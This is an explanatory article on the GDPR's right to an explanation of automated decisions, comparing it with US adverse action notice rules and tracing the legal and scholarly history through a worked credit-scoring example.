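# The right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR: what the law requires and what people have received

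## What the duty is and what an explanation can look like

The right to an explanation of automated decisions is a person's right to learn how and why a computer system reached a decision about them. In the European Union, it comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on the use of personal data, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR as a refinement of a 1995 directive that few companies had obeyed because the fines were so small. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, and *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows them marked up against the existing text.

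For example, a woman applies online for a loan and enters her income and how long she has lived at her address. The lender's software fetches her payment history from a credit agency, computes a credit score (a numerical estimate of how likely she is to repay) and turns her down within seconds, without any employee looking at the application. She is the affected person, or "data subject" in the regulation's wording, and the lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data.

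She can ask the lender for a copy of her data, an account of the logic behind the refusal, a review of the case by a human being, and a correction if something in the file is wrong. The lender has one month to reply. It can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells her so, with reasons, within the first month. If it decides not to act, it must tell her why within that month, and that she can complain to the data protection authority (the national regulator) or go to court. The requests are free unless the lender can show that they are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in which case it may charge her or refuse to act.

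### What the articles require

These entitlements come from several articles of the regulation, which is published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Three of them use the same wording to require the controller to tell the person that it uses automated decision-making and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences for her. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from her, such as the income she typed in, and she must be told at that time. Article 14(2)(g) covers data from elsewhere, such as the agency's payment history. The controller must then tell her within a reasonable period of at most a month, or sooner if it writes to her or passes the data to someone else before then. Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, so it applies when she requests the information.

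An applicant receives the Article 13 notice before the software has scored her, so it can only describe how the lender treats applicants in general. She can make an Article 15 request after the refusal, when there is a particular result to explain. Yet both articles describe the required information in the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. A scholarly dispute between 2016 and 2018 centred on whether the later request entitles her to anything more specific than the earlier notice.

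Article 12(1) requires any information the controller provides to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language, so a lender could publish its entire source code without meeting the requirement.

Article 22 limits the decisions themselves by giving people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, one that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human intervention. Although the article is worded as a right, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) treated it as a prohibition with exceptions in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. On his reading, a lender needs an exception before it automates its refusals, whether or not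 anyone objects. An Advocate General advises the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the opinion does not bind it.

Three exceptions allow a controller to take solely automated decisions: when they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person has explicitly consented. An online lender would normally rely on the contract or on consent, and in both cases Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must itself lay down suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. A controller may base such decisions on these data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial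 public interest, and only with safeguards in place.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer reviews each score and has the authority, the information and the time to change the outcome, that is meaningful human involvement, and Article 22 does not apply. The applicant may then also lose her claim to the logic involved, because Articles 13, 14 and 15 require that information "at least" for Article 22 decisions and leave open whether they require it for any others. (Recital 63 is broader and refers to the logic of any automatic processing of personal data.) Hoofnagle and colleagues see in the GDPR a clear policy preference for keeping humans in decision-making. Awkwardly, though, an applicant whose score was reviewed by a loan officer may have a weaker claim to know how the score worked than one whose refusal was fully automated. Both applicants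 keep the right to a copy of their data.

### Recital 71 and the word "explanation"

Articles 12 to 22 of the GDPR do not contain the word "explanation", but Recital 71, in the preamble, does. Both the recital and Article 22(3) list human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to challenge the decision as safeguards. The recital also includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", which Article 22(3) omits.

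The omission matters because a recital binds less than an article. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons. The *Joint Practical Guide*, EUR-Lex's drafting manual for EU legislation, requires recitals to use non-mandatory language and bars them from containing rules that impose duties or confer rights. Recital 71 therefore uses "should" throughout, where Article 22 uses "shall". The manual also bars recitals that call for a measure without giving a reason for it. Recital 71 comes close to breaking that rule because it calls for an explanation without giving a separate reason for one, and Article 22(3) has no matching words for it to justify.

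Recitals carry weight in interpretation. According to the British government's explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, a reader of EU legislation usually starts from the words of the provision and, if they are ambiguous, may turn to the recitals to establish its purpose. The phrase "meaningful information" is ambiguous enough to justify turning to the recitals.

A recital cannot narrow the right that an article grants. Recital 63 describes the right of access as a means for people to be aware of the processing of their data and to verify that it is lawful. In *FT Copies of medical records* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a controller must provide a free first copy of the data even to a person who wants it for another purpose. A refused applicant can therefore ask for her file to prepare a lawsuit or to improve her next application.

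The Court of Justice of the European Union has also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it found that the article itself contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, so the right no longer depends on the recital alone. It is harder to say what the lender should write in its letter.

### One refusal, explained four ways

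Suppose the lender computes its credit score like this:

Score = 400 + (5 × income in thousands of euros) + (10 × years at current address) − (40 × missed payments)

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 500. The applicant earns €28,000, has lived at her address for one year and has two missed payments on file. Her score is 400 + 140 + 10 − 80 = 470, so the lender refuses her because she is 30 points short.

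The lender could send her the formula. If she also has the threshold and the figures in her file, she can calculate the 470 herself and see the whole basis for the decision. This works because the formula has three inputs and uses only multiplication and addition. Disclosing a model with thousands of parameters in the same way would not help most people understand the decision, and would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of a concise and intelligible form.

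The lender could instead describe the general factors: "We consider your income, the time you have lived at your address and your payment history." She would understand this, but it is equally true of every applicant, including those the lender approved, and the lender could have written it before she applied. It works better as an advance notice than as an explanation of why the lender rejected her in particular.

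A feature attribution is more personal. It divides the model's output among the inputs and shows how much each one counted, which requires something to compare her with. Take the average applicant, who earns €32,000, has spent five years at the same address and has 0.5 missed payments. That applicant scores 590, or 120 points more than she does, and the attribution splits up the 120:

| Factor | Points per unit | Her file | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap |
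|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −40 | 2 | 0.5 | −60 |
| Years at address | +10 | 1 | 5 | −40 |
| Income (€ thousands) | +5 | 28 | 32 | −20 |
| Score | | 470 | 590 | −120 |

She can now see that missed payments lowered her score the most and income the least. But these numbers account for the 120 points between her and the average applicant, while she was refused for being 30 points below the threshold. They also depend on whom she is compared with. Someone with her income, five years at the address and no missed payments also scores 590. The gap is again 120 points, but missed payments now account for 80 of them, the address for 40 and income for none, and this attribution is as correct as the first.

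The last option is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The lender would have approved her with an income of €34,000 (a score of exactly 500), one fewer missed payment (510), or three more years at her address (500). Each of these explanations fits in a sentence and needs no arithmetic from the reader, but each leaves out most of the system. Somebody told only about the income would never learn that the lender counts years at an address. Combinations also work, such as €2,000 more income and two more years at the address, which together add 30 points. Whoever writes the letter therefore has to choose which of many true statements to send.

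In this example, all four explanations are exact because the formula is simple enough to read directly. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, distinguishes such models from those too complex to trace from input to output. A lender using a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about income, employment and credit history, can follow the path to the refusal and report it. For complex models, developers use separate methods after the fact to approximate what the model did. Douglas argues that these approximations are too unreliable to support an appeal. Researchers have been testing that claim since 2017.

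### When the file is wrong

Now suppose that one of the two missed payments never happened and the agency recorded it by mistake. Her correct score is 510, and the lender should have approved her. She knows she once missed a payment but doesn't know that her file lists two. Which of the four letters would let her discover the error?

The list of general factors, by contrast, is the same whether the file is right or wrong, so at best it gives her a reason to check her payment history.

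The formula would reveal the error if she did the calculation. She enters what she knows about herself, including one missed payment, and gets 510, which should have been enough. If the letter also states her score of 470, she can see that it is 40 points lower, which is the effect of one missed payment. An €8,000 difference in income would have the same effect, so she can't be certain where the mistake is, but she knows there is one. The formula is the hardest explanation to read, but it exposes the error most reliably, at least when it is this short and the applicant is patient enough to work through it.

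The attribution alone doesn't show the applicant that her file is wrong. "Missed payments: −60" will seem plausible to her, because she did miss a payment and expects that to lower her score. With a correct file the figure would have been −20, but she can't tell that −60 is wrong unless she also knows the points per payment and the average applicant's record. The error also makes missed payments the largest item, when on the correct data it would be her short time at the address, at −40. If the lender prints the input beside the contribution ("2 missed payments: −60"), she will see the error at once.

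The same is largely true of the counterfactuals. "One missed payment fewer and we would have approved you" sounds to her like a remark about the payment she did miss. "One missed payment instead of two" shows her that the lender has counted one too many. The other two counterfactuals could harm her, because they tell her to earn another €6,000 a year or stay put for three years to reach a score of 500 on a false record, when her true record already gave her 510.

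In every version, she finds the error by seeing the recorded data, which the GDPR provides for separately. The opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to her personal data, and Article 15(3) obliges the lender to supply a copy. The Court of Justice made the same distinction in 2025, when it placed checking the accuracy of one's data under those opening words and not under the provision on the logic involved. The copy alone would show her two missed payments where there should be one, but not whether the extra one affected the decision. If the error had instead been €1,000 too little income, correcting it would have raised her score to 475 without changing the decision. To know that an error was decisive, she needs both the data and some account of how the lender used them, so a careful applicant would request both.

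### What people want an explanation for

How useful these letters are depends on the applicant's goal. She may want to understand the refusal, correct her data, contest the decision, or change her conduct so that her next application succeeds.

The first three have clear support in the law. The Court of Justice described the right of access as a way for people to check that their data are correct and lawfully processed. It held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the information about the logic is to let people express their point of view and contest the outcome, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. Custers and Heijne (2022) likewise treat the right of access as essential for exercising other data rights.

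The applicant has a separate right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. Under Article 18, she can have the use of the data restricted while the controller checks their accuracy. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects a record must inform those to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the agency holds the false record, the lender should learn of the correction this way. None of these articles reverses the refusal. For that, she has to contest it under Article 22(3) or apply again.

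A person can also contest a decision when every figure in the file is right. Suppose both missed payments were real but fell during a stay in hospital, or she moved house last year for a better job and thinks it unreasonable to count the move against her. To make either argument, she has to know that the factor counted and roughly how much. She could learn this from the formula or an attribution, but not from a single counterfactual about income, which might lead her to use her appeal to argue about her salary.

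An applicant may also want to do better next time, which is not among the purposes that the Court of Justice set out. An explanation that serves this purpose tells her how to satisfy the lender's rule, not how to contest the rule or the refusal. Counterfactuals suit it best, provided that they concern something she can change. She may be able to raise her income, and she can stay where she is, but she cannot undo a payment that she really did miss, so being told that one fewer missed payment would have been enough gives her nothing to act on. The advice can also go out of date. If the lender raises its threshold to 520 during the three years she spends waiting, it will refuse her again when she returns with the 500 points it told her to get.

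## 1970 to 2016: credit notices, early data laws and the drafting of the GDPR

Americans who were refused a loan could demand the reasons about forty years before the GDPR applied. Two federal statutes require different disclosures from lenders, who often make both in the same letter.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers information that a lender gets from others. If a consumer report (the file a credit agency sells) contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. PYMNTS explains in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) that someone refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. Congress later required lenders that use a credit score to disclose it, generally with no more than four key factors that lowered it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US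 consumer finance regulator, noted in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the Act also binds employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers the lender's own decision. Congress passed it to end discrimination against women and later extended it to race, age and other grounds. In 1976 Congress added the duty to give reasons. An earlier CFPB circular, printed in the Federal Register (2022), takes the purposes of that duty from the Senate's report and later court rulings. Lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants could correct a mistake or improve their credit.

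Under Regulation B, as set out in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and include either the reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days, after which the lender has 30 days to supply them. The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must be specific. It can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or meet its internal standards. It also can't copy out the key factors behind a credit agency's score, because those explain the score and not the lender's decision.

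### From a score to reason codes

Lenders choose the reasons for each refusal from a list of short standard phrases, known as reason codes. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, accepts two methods of choosing them, and any other that produces substantially similar results. In both of the named methods, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The average covers either all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

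The choice can change the letter. The applicant in the earlier example scored 470 when she needed 500. Suppose that people who only just pass earn €30,000 on average, have spent three years at their address and have two missed payments.

| Factor | Her file | Average of all applicants | Points she is behind | Average of those who just passed | Points she is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
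| Years at address | 1 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 20 |
| Income (€ thousands) | 28 | 32 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Score | 470 | 590 | 120 | 500 | 30 |

Her reasons are missed payments, length of residence and income, in that order, when she is compared with all applicants, but only length of residence and income when she is compared with those who just passed. The lender calculates a feature attribution and leaves out the numbers. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list just "length of residence", and she may not know whether one year was too short or too long. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

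If the agency recorded one of her two missed payments by mistake, she could not tell from the second letter, even though the mistake led the lender to refuse her the loan. She would have to rely on the other statute, which requires the lender to name the agency and lets her get a copy of her file and dispute the entry.

The commentary requires the reasons in the letter to describe factors the lender actually scored or considered, however odd they look to the applicant (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. When a lender scores applications and then has an employee assess those that pass, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. The lender must also give reasons for a decision made entirely by an employee, based on what that employee reviewed.

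### What remains of the 2022 and 2023 guidance

Selecting reasons this way is easy when a score is a sum of separate points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so the lender has no separate points to rank.

In its May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The CFPB did not ban methods that explain a model after the fact, but it warned in a footnote in the Federal Register text that they only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

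The September 2023 circular was about the wording of the letters. Form C-1, one of the CFPB's sample forms for Regulation B, has a part for the principal reasons, which many lenders fill in by ticking boxes. The regulator said that ticking the closest box is unlawful if it isn't the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history". As an earlier example, the CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which another federal agency alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

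Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The agency said then that it might reissue some of them, according to *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a newsletter from the law firm WBK.

The duty to give reasons survives, however, because it comes from the Act, Regulation B and the commentary. The circulars quoted those requirements but were statements of policy that created no obligations of their own. A lender that cannot identify the factors its model used still cannot "accurately describe" them, as the commentary requires. But it no longer faces a published commitment from the regulator to read the rule that way, with worked examples against which to judge its letters.

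In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the adverse action notices among the parts left unchanged. The lawsuits against the amendments, including the one Rouzer (2026) announced in October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, also concern provisions other than the notices. Still, the notices may now be less useful as evidence. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of "length of residence", and suspects that this factor disadvantages her ethnic group, can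 no longer rely on Regulation B to argue that the effect alone is illegal.

The regulator's current position on complex models is less clear. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported in July that, according to the agency, lenders that use proprietary or machine-learning models still have to meet their disclosure duties. That matches the core of the 2022 circular. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported criticism of another bank regulator, the OCC. The advocacy group Better Markets says the OCC's new AI framework for examining national banks ignores the risk that applicants will be refused without clear reasons. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. American applicants already have that guarantee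 in law, so the complaint about supervision is more significant.

### France in 1978 and the Directive of 1995

According to Hoofnagle and colleagues, the United States and Europe started from the same principles of fair information handling. The United States made them binding only on federal agencies and credit reporting businesses, while European countries, in the same decade, applied them to nearly everyone who processed personal data.

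France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 already contained the main elements of the later European rules. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them. This right was broader than the GDPR's guarantee in that it also covered decisions that were not fully automated, so a borrower whose bank manager relied on a computer score could invoke it.

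By 1990 the European Commission feared that differences between national laws would hinder trade within the common market, so it proposed the Data Protection Directive, which the EU adopted in 1995. Article 15 required member states to grant people a right much like the one now in Article 22 of the GDPR, but only against decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Under Article 12(a), people could obtain "knowledge of the logic involved" in any automatic processing of their data, at least where it led to such decisions. Under Recital 41, this right must not harm trade secrets or the copyright in software, but these concerns could not justify refusing all information.

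Scholars came to call Article 15 a dead letter because courts and regulators hardly ever applied it. This was partly because of how it was drafted. Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar in Oslo, pointed out in *Minding the Machine* (2001) that it did not directly prohibit anything. It required states to create a right, and a company could keep automating decisions until somebody exercised that right. Few people would, since a refusal letter did not have to mention that software had made the decision. The exception for contracts also covered many loan applications. A lender could rely on it even after refusing someone, provided it had suitable safeguards, such as a way for the applicant to give her point of view. The Directive did not require the lender to let her contest the decision or have an employee review it.

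Involving an employee took a decision outside Article 15, and the employee might contribute very little. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes staff who rubber-stamp a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skill to assess it, or because they want to avoid blame. Low fines also weakened the law. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could impose, over its tracking of users.

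### The SCHUFA ruling of 2014

A lawsuit in Germany seriously tested the right to know the logic. A woman could not at first get finance for a car because SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, had supplied incorrect information about her. She asked the agency for her data and an explanation of how it had calculated her scores, found its replies inadequate and sued.

Since 2010, German law had required credit agencies to explain how a score came about and what it meant, in terms specific to the case and generally understandable. But on 28 January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled against her (case VI ZR 156/13). SCHUFA had to tell her which personal data it held and which it had used to calculate the score. It did not have to reveal the formula, including the weight of each item and the comparison groups it had placed her in, because the legislature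 had meant to protect these as trade secrets.

The court found that the Directive did not require more. It also observed that a score leads to an automated decision only if the lender acts on it alone, without examining the case further. If a person at the lender still makes the final decision, the score only helps to prepare it. The Court of Justice took a different view of SCHUFA's scores in 2023.

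Under the German ruling, the applicant in the example would receive the data in her file but not the points attached to them. She could spot the false missed payment, which an American letter might omit, but she could not tell whether it counted more than her income. American lenders have had to rank such factors for every refusal since the 1970s. Recital 41 warned against refusing all information, but this did little for her because a list of inputs is some information.

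### The word "explanation" in the GDPR negotiations

The Commission's proposal for the GDPR, published in January 2012, contained no right to an explanation. Its Article 20, which became Article 22, gave human intervention as an example of a suitable safeguard. The proposed right of access covered the consequences of profiling but did not mention the logic behind it.

The European Parliament added both missing elements in the position it adopted in March 2014. It extended the right of access to include "meaningful information about the logic involved" in any automated processing. In Article 20(5), it required the safeguards to include a human assessment and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Parliament also wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have made it harder to avoid the rule by giving an employee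 a token role.

The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its version in June 2015. Its article listed human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision. An explanation of the decision appeared only in Recital 58. The negotiators kept this arrangement in the final text they agreed in December 2015, and the recital became Recital 71. They also dropped the word "predominantly" and required information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions.

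The move made the wording ambiguous. In Parliament's draft, "such assessment" plainly meant the human assessment, so the explanation would have come from whoever reviewed the case. Recital 71 refers to "human intervention" instead but still mentions a decision reached after "such assessment", which could mean either the human review or the software's original evaluation. Someone who never asks for a review could use the recital to ask why the software refused them only if the phrase has the second meaning.

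### Reasons with every refusal, or information on request

The American rule covers even people who would never think of asking for an explanation. A lender must send a rejected applicant the reasons or at least tell her that she can have them, whether software or a loan officer refused her. Under the GDPR, a person normally has to request any information about her own case, and an employee's involvement in the decision can weaken her claim.

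An applicant who asks for an explanation can get more under the GDPR than under Regulation B. She can also get a copy of her data and, if the decision was solely automated, request a human review. Regulation B provides no such review, so an applicant who missed payments while in hospital may learn that they counted against her, but the lender does not have to listen to her reasons. The GDPR also applies to employers, landlords and universities, whether or not they bought a credit report.

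The short list is easier to enforce, though. A regulator can compare four stated reasons with the factors a model scored, while lenders and courts had to argue over how much detail counted as "meaningful information". But a letter that gives "length of residence" as a reason can satisfy Regulation B and still be of little use to the person who receives it.

Colorado will soon combine the two approaches. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a state law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct errors. An applicant there would see the second missed payment in her record even if the bank never listed it among its reasons.

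## 2016 to 2018: does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

In June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, the Oxford researchers Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the regulation would give people a new right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Journalists, a committee of the British parliament and Britain's data protection regulator soon made similar claims.

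In the short legal part of the paper, Goodman and Flaxman pointed out that Article 22 requires safeguards, and that Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an explanation of an algorithm's decision should at least tell people how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that they could see which factors matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Such an explanation is easy to give for a linear formula but very hard for a neural network, so they urged computer scientists to design models that people can understand.

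Both of those sample questions are about the model in general, not why it refused a particular applicant, although the paper's summary describes a right to an explanation of that kind of individual decision. The best-known reply to the paper was based on this difference.

### The case against the right

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separated two meanings of "explanation". The first is an account of how a system works, such as the types of data it uses, its decision tree and what a low score leads to. The second is an account of a specific decision, including the applicant's score, the data behind it and the weight each item carried. They also separated explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a lender scores an applicant, it can only describe the system. Afterwards it could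 also explain the decision, but Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR never obliges it to do more than describe the system. They called the applicant's right to that description a "right to be informed".

Wachter and colleagues looked for a stronger right in three places, beginning with Article 22(3). That article lists three safeguards but not an explanation of the decision, which Recital 71 adds. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may "cast light on" the interpretation of a rule but cannot itself be a rule. Wachter and colleagues found nothing ambiguous in the list for the recital to clarify. They also thought the negotiators had deliberately left the explanation out of the article, since Parliament's draft had included it.

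The wording is less clear than they suggested. Controllers must take "suitable measures", which include "at least" the three on the list. This leaves open what else is suitable, and Recital 71 suggests an explanation. The drafting history does show that the negotiators declined to make an explanation a fixed requirement, but they kept the mention of it in the recital when they could have deleted it.

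Wachter and colleagues also accused Goodman and Flaxman of mixing the non-binding recital with the binding articles. That seems unfair, because Goodman and Flaxman based their claim about explanations on Articles 13 and 14. They cited Recital 71 when discussing discrimination, and noted there that recitals are not law.

Articles 13 and 14 were the second possible source of the right, and Wachter and colleagues had a stronger argument against finding it there. The Article 13 notice comes before there is any decision to explain. They admitted that the Article 14 notice is less clear-cut, because the controller can have up to a month to send it. An online lender that fetches a payment history and refuses the applicant seconds later could therefore send the notice after the refusal. Even so, the two articles describe the required information in the same words, and it would be strange if an applicant's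 right to reasons depended on how long the lender took to send the notice.

They added that Articles 13 and 14 refer only to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, and said that neither paragraph deals with safeguards. This is wrong about paragraph 4, which requires "suitable measures to safeguard" people whose sensitive data a controller uses. The error matters little because paragraph 4 doesn't mention an explanation either.

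### The same words in the right of access

The right of access in Article 15(1)(h) was the hardest of the three provisions for Wachter and colleagues to rule out as a source of a right to explanation of individual decisions, because a person can use it at any time, including after a refusal. They relied mainly on the wording that Article 15 shares with the notice duties, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", which the German version renders as intended effects. They also argued that if legislators had wanted the article to cover individual decisions, they could have used the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached", as they did in Recital 71.

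The repetition is good evidence for their view. Much of the rest of Article 15(1), such as the purposes of the processing and who receives the data, also repeats what the notices must contain, so an access request often gives people information they should already have.

The word "envisaged" is weaker evidence because it describes the consequences, not the logic, and a decision can have future consequences after the lender has made it. For example, the applicant who scored 470 might find that the refusal counts against her next application. The German wording cannot settle the matter either, because all language versions of an EU law have equal weight.

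Wachter and colleagues also pointed to national practice under the 1995 Directive. In France and Britain, controllers had to disclose the factors they considered but not the exact weights. German law gave people a right of access to the "logical structure" of the processing and a separate right to have the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision explained. Wachter and colleagues argued that Germany would not have needed the second right if the first already covered those reasons.

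Germany's answer did not bind the rest of the EU, and there were few court rulings to cite. In the 2014 SCHUFA case, the judges found no automated decision, so they did not decide how much of the logic behind such a decision a person could demand. Austria's data protection commission had indicated in 2007 that the logic could include both the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, but it was speaking hypothetically because the complainant had relied on a different provision.

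Wachter and colleagues left the question open. They listed four ways a right to have specific decisions explained could still arise, including a new national law and voluntary action by controllers. They thought it most plausible that courts would find the right in Article 22(3) or Article 15, although they called the Article 15 route "plausible (but unlikely)". The Court of Justice took the Article 15 route in 2025, and Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls this resolution of the debate unexpected.

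They supported a right to explanation and recommended writing it into Article 22(3). They also recommended letting a trusted third party inspect systems that companies wanted to keep secret. They objected that people were praising the GDPR for a protection its drafters had not clearly provided.

### "Meaningful" to whom?

Two replies appeared in the same journal later in 2017. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, agreed that no single provision is labelled a "right to explanation" but argued that Articles 13 to 15 provide one. They argued that "meaningful" information must be meaningful to the applicant, who usually has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must at least enable her to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law.

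Under this reading, the word "meaningful" affects what the law requires. The 1995 Directive gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved", and the GDPR's drafters replaced "knowledge" with "meaningful information". Wachter and colleagues took the new wording as a further step towards general descriptions. But a general description may not help an applicant contest her refusal, and it would then fail the functional test.

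Explaining the system is also hard to separate from explaining a decision. A lender that discloses its whole formula has described only the system, but the applicant who scored 470 could use the formula to work out why she was refused. Wachter and colleagues accepted that this can happen with simple models, so the dispute was partly about how much of the system a lender had to describe.

Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, used a different term, "legibility", to mean transparency combined with comprehensibility. They applied it to both a system's "architecture", or how it is built, and its "implementation", or how an organisation uses it in practice. A lender could describe its scoring model correctly and still leave out that it refuses everyone below 500, but legibility of implementation would require it to disclose that rule.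 They based this on reading Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22. Their interpretation fits Article 12, which requires information to be intelligible, but "legibility" is their own word, and the GDPR doesn't define how much must be legible.

### Can anyone contest a decision without reasons?

Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, started from the right to contest an automated decision, which is in Article 22(3) but was not in the 1995 Directive. They argued that for this right to be meaningful, a controller must at least hear the challenge and consider its merits. They also argued that a fair procedure would normally require the controller to give reasons for the decision, because people can't argue against reasons they don't know.

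Wachter and colleagues included a version of this argument among their plausible routes to a right to explanation, but they also gave a counterexample. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, a person could require a controller to take a new decision without learning anything about the old one. If contesting a decision only means asking for a new one, an applicant can do it without being told the reasons for the first.

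The wording of Article 22(3) counts against that thin version. It lists human intervention, expressing a point of view and contesting the decision as separate entitlements. If contesting only meant that an employee would decide again, it would add almost nothing to human intervention. Read this way, the right to contest is probably the article's best support for requiring reasons for individual decisions. It also avoids the timing problem, because a person can only contest a decision that has already been made.

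The argument for a right to explanation based on Article 22(3) covers fewer decisions than the right of access, because Article 22(3) does not apply to automated decisions authorised by law, for example to detect tax fraud. For those decisions, the argument has to rest on the safeguards in the authorising law.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the sceptics, still held in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with Russell, that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. The paper proposed counterfactual explanations, which controllers could offer without revealing how their models work.

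### A right that might not help

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to explanation would do much good even if it existed. They found the law unclear about when a person could use the right, and they doubted that the explanations computer scientists were developing would match what lawyers meant by "meaningful information". Their larger worry was a "transparency fallacy", in which everyone mistakes giving people information for giving them a remedy.

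Edwards and Veale (2018) added in a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. A refused loan applicant, for example, has to suspect that software made the decision, know that she can ask about it, write to the right company, wait a month, understand the answer and then build a case from it. Most people will give up before the end, and those with the least time and money will probably give up first.

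An individual explanation can also fail to reveal harm to a group. Edwards raised this again in a seminar at the University of Edinburgh (2019), asking whether individual remedies suit problems that affect particular groups or society as a whole. Goodman and Flaxman had already built an example, though they didn't draw that conclusion from it. They simulated a lender with data on 500 people, in which white and non-white borrowers each had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved applicants only if the lower end of the margin of error for their estimated chance of repayment was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the data, the lender had too few records to estimate their chance of repayment with confidence, so it refused them all while approving every white applicant.

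If a refused applicant asked this lender for reasons, it might say that it could not estimate her chance of repaying with enough confidence. That would be true, but she would not learn that the lender had refused everyone else in her group. A regulator or an auditor could find this pattern by comparing many decisions, but she has only her own letter.

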